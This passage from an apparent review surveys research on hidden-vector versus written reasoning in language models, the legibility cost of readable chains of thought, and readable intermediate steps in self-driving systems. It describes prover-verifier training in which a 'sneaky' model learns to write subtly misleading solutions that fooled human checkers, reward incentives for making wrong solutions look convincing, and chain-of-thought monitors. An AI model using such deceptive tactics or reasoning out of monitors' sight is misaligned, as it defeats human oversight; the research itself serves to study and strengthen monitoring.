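On arithmetic, Coconut achieved two thirds of the accuracy gain that written reasoning gives over answering immediately. The pause markers achieved much less, so feeding the vectors back evidently helped. On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points, but so did models that received no vectors. Most of that gain must therefore come from the gradual training.

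The written baseline on ProsQA was also weak. Its training solutions contained only the correct chain of facts, so the model never learned to search in writing. It had to pick the right first step immediately, and when it picked wrongly, it often invented a fact to reach an answer. A model trained on written searches that included wrong turns would have been a fairer comparison.

### Several paths in one vector

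The theoretical case for hidden vectors is stronger. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single vector can follow many paths at once. For example, a town has one-way streets from A to B, A to C, B to D, C to E, and F to G. The question is whether a driver who starts at A can reach E or G.

Each place $v$ has its own vector $u_v$ of length 1, at right angles to all the others. In the construction, the hidden vector after $c$ steps is

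$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v\in V_c} u_v,$$

where $V_c$ is the set of places the driver can reach in at most $c$ streets. It starts as $\{A\}$, becomes $\{A,B,C\}$ after one step and $\{A,B,C,D,E\}$ after two. To answer, the network compares the final vector with each candidate. The product with $u_E$ is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, and the product with $u_G$ is 0, so the answer is E. A model that writes one place at a time might try B, get stuck at D and have to go back for C.

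Two layers are enough for this. The first copies each street's start and end to a single position. In the second, the hidden vector attends to every street that starts at a place it already contains, and adds the places where those streets end. A filter then removes noise and makes the weights equal again.

Hidden reasoning needs as many steps as the graph's diameter, which is the number of streets between the two places that are furthest apart. The best known method for written reasoning takes on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ places. With 100 places and a diameter of 10, hidden reasoning takes 10 steps and written reasoning takes roughly 10,000. But Zhu and colleagues point out that nobody has proved that written reasoning needs so many, so a better written method may exist. Their vectors also have to be wide, with at least one number for every place in the vocabulary for all the directions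 to be at right angles.

They then trained a two-layer network on a version of ProsQA. It was almost always right when it reasoned in hidden vectors, but only about 75% of the time when it reasoned in writing. A 12-layer network with written reasoning reached 83%. Guessing would score 50%. The hidden vectors were more similar to the representations of reachable places than to those of unreachable ones, as the proof would suggest.

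### Do the hidden steps do the work?

A vector can look like a set of places without being what produces the answer. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 with several methods, then removed the hidden steps when the model was in use. One method, CODI, trains a model with hidden steps to match the internal state of a model that has just finished writing its reasoning.

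| Method | Graph task, with hidden steps | Graph task, without | Arithmetic, with hidden steps | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause markers | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut with training stages mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

On ProsQA, the graph task, Coconut hardly needed its hidden steps. The model with pause markers showed the same signs of searching through several paths, although no vector was ever fed back into it. In arithmetic, however, Coconut lost most of its accuracy without the hidden steps.

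The 39.1% in the last row looks odd because the model did better without its hidden steps. In that version, training kept returning to other stages, some of which still had written steps. The model may therefore have gone back to writing out its steps when the hidden ones were removed, which would explain why its score came close to the 41.9% of a model with ordinary written reasoning.

Removing part of a network can give misleading results if the network has another way to get the same answer. Aswal and colleagues therefore also gave a model the wrong question and copied in the hidden steps from its run on the right one. On the graph task, this did nothing to restore the original answer. On arithmetic, copying in all the hidden steps together restored the original answer better than copying in any other part they tried, for both Coconut and CODI.

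Coconut's best-known advantage over written reasoning is therefore poor evidence for parallel search in hidden vectors, at least in GPT-2. The two-layer network of Zhu and colleagues may depend more on its vectors, since it has fewer layers in which to search in a single pass. Testing this would require a version with pause markers, but they compared the network only with written reasoning and immediate answers.

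Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, test directly whether a hidden representation $T$ can replace a passage of reasoning. They measure how far the model's predictions for the following text move when $T$ takes the passage's place, and compare this with leaving the passage out altogether:

$$R(T) = 1 - \frac{\text{divergence with } T \text{ in place of the text}}{\text{divergence with nothing in its place}}.$$

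If leaving the passage out gives a divergence of 2 and using $T$ gives 0.5, then $R$ is 0.75. This is similar to testing whether the vector is sufficient. Three methods that add hidden steps to an existing model without further training failed this and three other tests. Methods with training generally replaced the text better.

### Where each form has a provable advantage

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares written reasoning with Coconut and with *looped transformers*, which run the same layers over the whole sequence repeatedly. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions. A looped model that is wide enough can do four of them at once, then two, then one, so it needs three rounds, while a model that writes one result at a time needs seven steps.

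In general, hidden reasoning needs as many rounds as the longest chain of operations that depend on one another, and written reasoning needs as many steps as there are operations. For an input of length $n$ and a number of rounds that grows like $\log^k n$, they prove that

$$\text{hidden}[\log^k n] = \mathsf{TC}^k, \qquad \text{written}[\log^k n] \subseteq \mathsf{TC}^{k-1}.$$

$\mathsf{TC}^k$ is the class of problems that circuits of depth $\log^k n$ and reasonable size can solve. Under standard but unproved assumptions, the first class is larger, so hidden reasoning can solve more problems in the same number of steps.

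That advantage is in speed rather than final ability. Li and colleagues proved that a model allowed to write enough steps can evaluate any circuit of reasonable size, including all the circuits in this comparison.

Written reasoning has an advantage in estimating large counts, such as the number of ways to colour a map so that neighbouring regions differ. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it can draw many random samples and estimate the total from them. Xu and Sato show that written reasoning can approximate some counts this way that hidden reasoning can't, if the hidden reasoning always follows the same steps for the same input. The advantage comes from randomness rather than from the use of words, so hidden reasoning with some random noise added might well gain it too.

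### Looped transformers narrow the gap

Early hidden-vector methods performed about as well as written reasoning in very small models but fell behind in larger ones. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) aims to close this gap with a method called LOTUS. LOTUS places six blocks of 25 blank positions between the question and the answer, then runs the model over all 150 positions six times, feeding each round's output into the next. The model then answers from the final vectors.

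During training, each block has to match one step of a written solution. The final vector at each position must predict the corresponding token through the same output layer the model uses for ordinary text. The table gives accuracy on school arithmetic. The earlier method in the table is CODI with SIM-CoT, an addition that trains each hidden vector to predict its written step through a separate decoder.

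| Model | Answers at once | Written reasoning | Earlier hidden-vector method | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | 19.1% | 42.7% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 28.8% | 58.4% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 38.3% | 71.5% | 62.3% | 70.0% |

The earlier method's shortfall grew from 0.1 to 9.2 points as model size increased. LOTUS stayed within 1.5 points, and adding CODI's training target brought the largest model to 70.6%. On three other sets of arithmetic problems, the largest LOTUS model averaged 63.9%, compared with 62.1% for written reasoning. LOTUS was ahead on the two easier sets and one point behind on the set with large numbers.

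LOTUS still relies on written reasoning, because it learns from written solutions token by token. Without that training signal, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.3%. The training also lets a person partly read the hidden steps. When Fan and colleagues passed the final vectors through the output layer, the most likely token matched the written solution 71% of the time. The answer still comes from the vectors, though, so anything else they contain could affect it without appearing in those tokens.

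### Longer reasoning

School arithmetic needs only a few short steps. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026) applies two ways of training hidden steps to longer reasoning. One is CODI. The other, introduced in the paper, replaces each pair of words in a written solution with the average of their input vectors, and trains the model to predict both words of the next pair. The last two rows use MATH, a set of harder competition problems, with solutions the models had written themselves.

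| Task and style of reasoning | Model | Typical length when written | Written | Averaged words | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic, bare equations | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 27 tokens | 61.9% | 53.3% | 53.0% |
| School arithmetic, full sentences | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 70 tokens | 53.7% | 43.5% | 47.8% |
| MATH | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 350 tokens | 23.8% | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 547 tokens | 52.8% | 14.2% | 14.5% |

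On MATH, both kinds of hidden reasoning were well under half as accurate as written reasoning. CODI had to fit hundreds of tokens of work into ten vectors, but it did slightly worse with twenty, so lack of room can't be the whole explanation. The model with averaged words usually got the ordinary language right but made small mathematical errors, such as dropping a sign, that made all the later steps wrong.

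MATH problems are harder as well as longer, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of length. Yerram and colleagues also didn't test LOTUS. Each of its 150 positions stands for one token of a written solution, so it would need several times as many for a typical Qwen solution on MATH. Fan and colleagues tested LOTUS only on arithmetic word problems.

### Equal time is not equal computation

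LOTUS was faster than written reasoning. In the 3-billion-parameter model, its reasoning took 133 milliseconds per question, compared with 339 milliseconds for reasoning written in bare equations, and the whole response took 181 milliseconds instead of 384. When the written solutions were full sentences, LOTUS's reasoning was 6.9 times faster at almost the same accuracy (68.1% against 68.4%).

It gets this speed by doing more arithmetic at once. Six rounds over 150 positions require 900 token-sized computations, while a solution in bare equations has about 27 tokens. Xu and Sato defend comparing methods by number of rounds, arguing that writing one token at a time leaves most of a modern chip idle, so the extra arithmetic adds little time. That is reasonable for a single question, which is how Fan and colleagues measured speed. But a company that serves thousands of users at once can use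 the idle capacity for other people's questions, and the extra arithmetic would then leave less capacity for them.

With equal computation, the written model could use the same 900 tokens to write about thirty solutions to each problem and give the most common answer. This would probably put it further ahead.

None of these experiments shows an advantage for hidden vectors in a frontier model at equal computation. The largest model tested has 3 billion parameters, and at that size written reasoning still did slightly better on the main arithmetic test. Frontier models may write thousands of tokens on a hard problem. That is much closer to the MATH experiment, where hidden reasoning did badly, than to school arithmetic. The proofs give good reason to think hidden vectors could save steps on problems with many parallel branches, but the experiments so far provide little evidence that a large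 model loses accuracy by writing its reasoning down.

### Text or vectors between models

The same question arises when several models work together. Suppose one model reads a patient's long medical record and a second chooses a drug. Normally the first model writes a summary for the second, but it could instead pass on its internal state. For every token it reads, a transformer stores a pair of vectors at each layer, which it uses to produce later tokens. These stored vectors are called the key–value cache. Seddik and Fard describe Cache-to-Cache, a 2025 method that converts one model's cache into a form that suits another model and merges it into that model's own cache. Yu and colleagues list this kind of exchange as one of the main uses of hidden vectors, because the models no longer have to turn their states into words and back.

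Accuracy and speed need separate tests. The case for better accuracy rests on the data processing inequality: the first model computes its summary from its internal state, so the summary can't contain more information than that state. If the summary leaves out kidney disease, the second model can't take it into account, while the cache may still contain it. But the extra information helps only if the second model can use vectors that another network produced. Comparing the vectors only with a short summary would also favor the vectors, because giving the second model the full record would supply the missing diagnosis too, in a form that people can read.

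Whether sending the cache is faster than writing a summary depends on the connection. Suppose the first model has 32 layers and, for each token, stores two vectors of 1,024 sixteen-bit numbers at each layer. Its cache for a 2,000-token record takes up about 260 megabytes. Two chips in one machine that can exchange 10 gigabytes a second would transfer it in about 0.03 seconds, while writing a 100-token summary might take two seconds. Over an internet connection of 100 megabits a second, sending the cache would take 21 seconds, and the summary would be much faster.

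A doctor can also read the summary, notice that the kidney disease is missing, and add it before the second model chooses a drug. She could not check 260 megabytes of vectors this way.

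## What does it cost to make written reasoning easier to check?

A large model may lose little accuracy by writing down its reasoning, but the text isn't necessarily clear. Developers usually reward the model for a correct final answer, so training can favour any text that helps produce one. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero became very good at competition mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

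To measure how much accuracy a model loses when its reasoning has to be clear, researchers need to compare it with a model that also reasons in text but isn't pushed to be clear. They have pushed models toward clarity by making them convince a weaker checker, use only one language, get every step right, or follow a fixed format.

### Convincing a weaker checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from less heavily trained versions of the model, according to OpenAI's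 *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

The researchers then added a verifier, a small model with about a thousandth of the larger model's pretraining compute. In each round, the verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, using problems with known answers. The larger model, called the prover, then learns to write solutions that the verifier rates as correct. Half the time it is told to be helpful and reach the right answer, and half the time to be "sneaky" and reach a wrong one. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next training set, so a trick that worked in one round should stop working in the next.

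The prover's reward for a solution is

$$R = \begin{cases} a\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $V'$ is the verifier's score minus the average score for solutions to the same problem, and $a$ is 1 if the answer suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with $V'$ equal to 2, 0.5, −1 and −1.5, and only the second is wrong. The rewards are 2, −0.5, −1 and −1, so the two correct but unconvincing solutions earn less than the wrong but fairly convincing one. This could explain some of the accuracy the method loses. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles, which the verifier could tell apart without checking the mathematics.

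By the end of training, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's. The prover had also become more accurate, but it gained only half as much as the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60% for the prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness alone.

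The 20-point gap is specific to this experiment, which used one set of fairly easy problems. The researchers could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but clearer, though they knew of no principled way to choose when. The results also depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers with unclear solutions. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but unclear. The researchers can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

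The method also produces a model that is good at writing misleading solutions. Early ones often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound with one subtle error. In a pilot study, contractors became worse at judging them over successive rounds, although the researchers warn that the study had design flaws.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues think their estimate of the tax may be too high, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation to a reader. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to rewrite its solution. Kim and Lee tried this with Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, then trained a translator to keep that answer but rewrite the solution so that a smaller verifier could check it.

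| System | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and convincing | 22.3% |

The test had 1,024 problems, so the solver answered just one more correctly than the combined system. This small loss is unsurprising, because the training penalised the translator for changing an answer. It is less certain that the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee found them shorter and better structured, but did not test them on people.

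The 22.3% figure probably overstates the tax. The model behind that figure kept only about a quarter of the solver's gain over the starting point, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment. It also had to write its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge this could be another main cause of the gap.

Their reward also gives the translator little incentive to expose the solver's mistakes. When the solver's answer is wrong, a translation loses 2 points if the verifier rates it less convincing than average, but at most about 1.7 if the verifier rates it more convincing. The translator therefore scores higher by making a wrong solution look slightly more convincing than average.

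The split also changes what a reader can learn from the text, because the solver produces the answer before the translator starts writing. The answer therefore doesn't depend on the translation, which can help someone check the answer but may not show how the solver reached it. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's valid Lean proof hid the error in the argument it was supposed to translate.

### A reward for consistent language

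After R1-Zero, DeepSeek trained a more readable model, R1. To discourage it from mixing languages, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}.$$

If 900 of 1,000 words are in English, the language reward is 0.9. If a correct answer adds 1, a correct solution with that mixture earns 1.9 and a wrong solution entirely in English earns 1, so correctness still matters more.

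DeepSeek tested the effect on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Its performance stayed about the same in mathematics and fell slightly in coding. The company accepted the loss because people found the result more readable. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a similar tradeoff in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason in many languages. Removing its language reward raised accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English.

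On AIME 2024, R1-Zero scored 77.9%. An intermediate model trained on a few thousand readable examples scored 59.0%, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. After further stages, the finished R1 scored 79.8%. On a Chinese olympiad, the three scores were 88.1%, 58.0% and 78.8%. Because the stages also changed the data and the amount of training, these drops and recoveries don't show how much readability alone affects accuracy.

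The language reward is also a crude measure of readability, since confused reasoning entirely in English would receive full marks.

### Reasoning in the user's language

Someone who reads only Thai can't check reasoning written in English, however clear it is. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six models questions in 11 languages and asked them to reason in a specified language. The models often reasoned in English or Chinese anyway. The researchers then started each model's reasoning with a sentence, written in the requested language, saying that the model would think in that language. Each cell below gives the figure without that opening sentence and then with it.

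| Model | Used the requested language (AIME) | Accuracy, AIME | Accuracy, graduate science | Accuracy, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 7 billion | 48.5% → 90.7% | 17.4% → 8.3% | 25.5% → 19.2% | 50.5% → 48.9% |
| Distilled R1, 32 billion | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% | 40.3% → 33.4% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1, 32 billion | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% | 53.6% → 39.8% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

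This comparison is fairly well controlled because the model and the questions stay the same. On AIME, both larger models gave about a third fewer correct answers, and the smaller one gave about half as many. The declines on school mathematics were much smaller, and the larger R1 model improved slightly.

The likely cause is too little training in those languages. The 32-billion-parameter R1 model did better when it reasoned in English, even when the question was in another language. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found differences of only one or two points in languages with plenty of training data. In its larger models, the strictest method of controlling the language achieved almost complete compliance but the lowest accuracy. Qi and colleagues also gave a 7-billion-parameter model extra training with as few as 100 examples in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model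 then used the requested language more often, but its accuracy still fell.

The model could instead reason in English, and the reasoning could be translated into Thai afterwards. This would not change the model's accuracy, but the Thai reader would also have to trust the translation.

### Rewarding correct steps

A model can reach the right answer by a wrong method. Crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the same method incorrectly turns 26/63 into 2/3. A reward based only on the final answer gives the 16/64 solution full credit. Step-by-step grading, also called process supervision, would mark the crossing-out as a mistake.

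Early results seemed to disagree about whether grading the steps improves answers. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that rewarding only the final answer was enough to get few wrong answers and needed fewer labels. Feedback on the steps, or an approximation of it, mainly reduced errors in the reasoning. Getting readable, correct steps therefore took more labelling but didn't clearly make the answers better or worse.

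In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one grading model on people's judgements of individual steps and another on whether final answers were right. Each grader then picked the solution it rated highest from many attempts at each competition problem. The step grader's choices were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the answer grader.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The 2022 work used school arithmetic, while the later problems were much harder and gave a model more chances to make mistakes. The 2023 comparison also concerns a grader that chooses between finished solutions, so it doesn't show that rewarding each step during training makes the solver itself more accurate.

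Developers have since relied mainly on rewards for final answers. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason, it avoided using neural networks to grade either steps or answers, because it had found that models learn to exploit such a grader's weaknesses during long training. Retraining the grader would also have taken a lot of computing power. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how R1 developed, notes that the company had abandoned step-level grading early on, partly because it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

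DeepSeek also suspected that reasoning patterns set by people would keep a model from finding better ones. R1-Zero's success shows that a model can be highly accurate in mathematics without step-level grading. It leaves open whether a reliable step grader would have made the model less accurate, because DeepSeek's main practical objection to step graders was that they are unreliable.

### Strict output formats

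Software that uses a model's answer often needs it in a fixed form, such as JSON, a common notation for labelled data. A program can enforce the form by blocking every token that would break it. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the model's probabilities become

$$p'(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\sum_{y\in A} p(y)} \quad \text{for } x \in A.$$

Suppose a model is about to solve the earlier bakery problem, whose answer is 2,106. It gives 97% probability to words that would begin an explanation, 1.8% to the digit 2 and 1.2% to the digit 1. If the format allows only a number, the probabilities of 2 and 1 rise to 60% and 40%. The model then has to produce the first digit before it has done any arithmetic.

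Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that format restrictions made models worse at reasoning, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. Some of the harm came from the order of the output fields. In one test, GPT-3.5 put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before reasoning.

The company .txt, which makes software for enforcing formats, replied in *Say What You Mean* (2024) that the structured and unstructured tests had used different prompts. When it repeated three of the tasks with better-matched prompts, the structured answers were slightly more accurate. The company has a commercial interest in that result, but its criticism is sound, because the difference in prompts could have caused the loss.

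*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explains that a format should reduce accuracy when it permits only a short final answer, because the model loses the benefit of written steps. The CRANE method therefore lets the model reason freely and enforces the format only in marked sections, such as the final formula. On symbolic reasoning tasks, the researchers report gains of up to 10 percentage points over other methods, including ones that applied no format.

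DeepSeek made a similar choice. It rewarded R1-Zero for putting its reasoning and its answer between separate tags, but placed no requirements on the reasoning itself. A format can even help a model learn. *DeepDive* (2025) trained a model to answer difficult questions by searching the web. Without a reward for strict formatting, the model's score stayed near 8% on a sample of 266 questions. With the reward, it scored about two points higher. That is only about five questions, but the difference persisted at successive checks throughout training.

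### Easier monitoring without a separate reward

Training for correct answers made OpenAI's school mathematics solutions less clear, but similar training can also make a model's reasoning more informative to a monitor. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models with rewards only for correct answers and proper format. They then added hints to questions, and another model read the reasoning to work out whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their main score is

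$$\text{monitorability} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}.$$

Sensitivity is the share of influenced answers that the monitor detects, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. A monitor that detects 80% of influenced answers and clears 75% of uninfluenced ones would score 0.6.

| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
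|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because they compare the starting model with the best of several later versions, some of which will score well by chance. Even so, the choice of data clearly mattered. Adding a final stage of instruction-following tasks raised one model's best score from 0.54 to 0.64 and the other's from 0.42 to 0.57, although the versions with this stage also trained for longer.

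Accuracy and monitorability didn't reliably rise together. Instruction-following data gave the largest early gain in monitorability, but training on it alone didn't steadily improve the models' overall task performance. Allowing longer reasoning during training sometimes raised accuracy but reduced the gain in monitorability.

Xiong and colleagues measured whether written reasoning reveals what influenced an answer, not whether people find it easy to read. They linked the gains mainly to more predictable responses and greater attention to the question, and found no sign that the answers depended more on the written reasoning than before. The models may have become better at mentioning hints without explaining more fully how they reached their answers.

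### Can weaker models follow the reasoning?

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether stronger models' reasoning is useful to weaker ones. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They then showed two small models progressively more steps of a correct solution, and the small models tried to finish the problem at each stage. *Transfer utility* is the average accuracy across these stages. If a weak model were right 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time after successive quarters of the reasoning, its score would be 50%.

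| Reasoning model | Own accuracy | Rank for transfer utility, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of the most accurate models is the least useful to weaker ones. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. The models' ranks support this conclusion less strongly. The two most accurate models did badly on transfer utility, but the next two came first and third. The correlation between the overall ranks of all 12 models is about −0.17, which could easily be chance with so few models.

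A solution could score well just by stating its answer early. The researchers tested for this by removing every excerpt in which the answer had already appeared, and the ranking changed little. Weak monitors also tended to detect errors better in solutions with higher transfer utility in mathematics and logic, but this link was weaker on questions that depend on facts. No people took part, so a solution that helps a small model might still be tedious or confusing for a person.

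### Paying with computation

The models with the most useful reasoning tended to write a lot. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and QwQ-32B, which ranked fourth, averaged between 3,783 and 4,767 tokens, with many repeated steps and changes of approach. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens, and Gemma-3-12B averaged 686. Computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so an average OpenReasoning solution took about 22 times as much computation as one from Gemma. Length doesn't fully explain the ranking, which stayed similar after the researchers adjusted for it.

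A developer may be able to make a model's reasoning clearer without losing accuracy by using more computation. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI reported in December 2025 that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more computation overall to answer a question.

For example, suppose a model with 40 billion parameters needs 1,000 tokens to solve a problem, and one with 10 billion needs 6,000. Each of the smaller model's tokens takes a quarter of the computation, but it writes six times as many, so its answer takes 1.5 times as much in total. A comparison that matched the models only on accuracy would miss this difference. If the developer limited both models to the computation the larger one needs, the smaller one would have to stop after 4,000 tokens, before finishing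 the problem.

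## Do readable steps help or hurt in driving and robotics?

In driving and robotics, a readable step can do harm by taking too long as well as by leaving something out. A mathematics model can take an extra minute to reason, but a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres every second. These fields have also used readable steps, mostly lists of objects, for much longer than language models have.

### The object list

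In the classic self-driving design, perception software turns sensor readings into a list of lanes and nearby objects, with each object's position and speed. Prediction software estimates where each object will go, and a planner uses these estimates to choose a path. An engineer can compare the list with the video and see whether the software missed a cyclist. The lists are compact. *Enabling Level-4 Autonomous Driving on a Single $1k Off-the-Shelf Card* (2021) describes a system in which tracking and prediction reduce 5 megabytes of perception data per second to 200 kilobytes.

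The list can omit details that affect how the car should drive. Suppose two pedestrians are standing still at the kerb. One leans towards the road and hesitates, and has a 5% chance of stepping out in the next two seconds. The other is looking in a shop window and has a 0.1% chance. If the list records only position and speed, their entries are identical, and if both kinds of pedestrian are equally common, the best estimate for each is about 2.6%. Without information about posture, a car that slows whenever the chance exceeds 1% would lose time by slowing for both, and a car that slows only above 3% would be more dangerous because it would slow for neither.

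Prediction software usually also receives each person's recent positions, which would show a step forward and back but not a turn of the head. A designer could add posture to the list. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes another remedy, in which the prediction stage receives laser measurements and overhead views of the scene as well as the tracked objects, so some information reaches it without going through the list.

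Errors can also build up from one stage to the next. If the perception software deletes every detection with less than 50% confidence, the planner receives no information about a shape that has a 45% chance of being a child. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists compounding errors, information bottlenecks and hand-made filters like this one as weaknesses of the classic design.

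*CarPLAN* (2026) presents a learned planner that chooses actions using only the object list and a detailed map. It outperforms other learned planners in simulation, but the experiments assume perfect perception, so the list has none of the mistakes a real one would contain.

Designers can also use readable labels without making them a bottleneck. They can train a network with labels so that it learns which features to detect, even if it never produces the labels on the road. Or they can have the network output labels alongside its action, without using them to choose that action. As with the x-ray networks, only controlled comparisons can separate the effects of these uses from the effect of a bottleneck.

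### Depth and outlines in simulated driving

By 2019, researchers could train a network to steer directly from camera images. Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019), in *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, tested whether such networks still benefited from explicit descriptions of the scene. Their agents drove a car through a city and a dirt bike along trails in Grand Theft Auto V, and fought enemies in a version of Doom. Some agents received only the image. Others also received maps that a person can look at and check, showing each pixel's distance, object type, motion and surface colour.

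Giving agents correct maps from the game roughly doubled their success rate in both driving tasks, and agents in Doom killed over 20% more enemies. Maps of distance and object outlines helped most. Correct maps can contain information that the image lacks, so the researchers also had a small network predict the maps from the camera images. Agents given the predicted maps still did significantly better than agents given only the image.

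The predicted maps helped the agents cope with unfamiliar places. On routes used in training, agents with and without maps succeeded at least 94% of the time. In new areas, a network with the same structure but no training on maps needed about ten times as much data to perform as well as the network that predicted maps.

This is good evidence that readable labels can improve learned control, at least with only 3.5 hours of driving data. It doesn't show that the agents had to use the maps when steering, because Zhou and colleagues didn't test a network that learned to predict the maps without using them to steer. All the agents kept the original image, so the experiment can't measure how much worse an agent would do with only the maps.

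### UniAD and learned features

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, which keeps the readable outputs of the classic design but changes what passes between its stages. For each nearby car, one stage produces a learned vector. A person can see the position decoded from that vector, while the next stage receives the vector itself, which might also encode the car's slight drift towards the neighbouring lane. The planner can also use learned features of the whole scene.

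Hu and colleagues trained versions of a driving model with different sets of outputs. They measured how far each version's planned path was from the one a human driver took over the next few seconds, and how often the planned path would hit something.

| What the network learned besides planning | Distance from human path | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| All the readable outputs, on separate branches | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
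| Objects, road map and predicted movements, connected to the planner | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| The same, plus a map of the space others will occupy | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

Predicting the readable labels as extra outputs on separate branches made planning slightly worse, whereas predicting attributes in parallel had helped to identify birds. Connecting the stages made planning better than it was with no readable outputs. Collisions fell most when the map of occupied space was added. UniAD can also use this map directly, by pushing a finished path away from occupied squares.

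The improvement still doesn't show that the readable outputs are sufficient. Hu and colleagues mention cases in which UniAD planned a reasonable path even though its list of objects was incomplete. The learned features probably carried the missing information. That benefits the passenger, but it also means an engineer can't fully explain the path from the list.

### A test that hardly needs cameras

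These figures come from open-loop tests, in which the planner proposes a path from recorded driving data, and the recording then continues with what the human driver did. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that UniAD had not been tested in a closed loop, where its own decisions would affect the input it received next.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found a more serious problem. In nuScenes, the recordings that Hu and colleagues used, the car drives straight 73.9% of the time. A small network that received only the car's motion and a command such as "turn left" did about as well as leading planners that use cameras. Li and colleagues therefore added a measure of how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road. They also built a simple planner that needs no readable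 labels. The camera-based planners below did not receive the car's speed.

| Planner | Distance from human path | Collisions | Kerb crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
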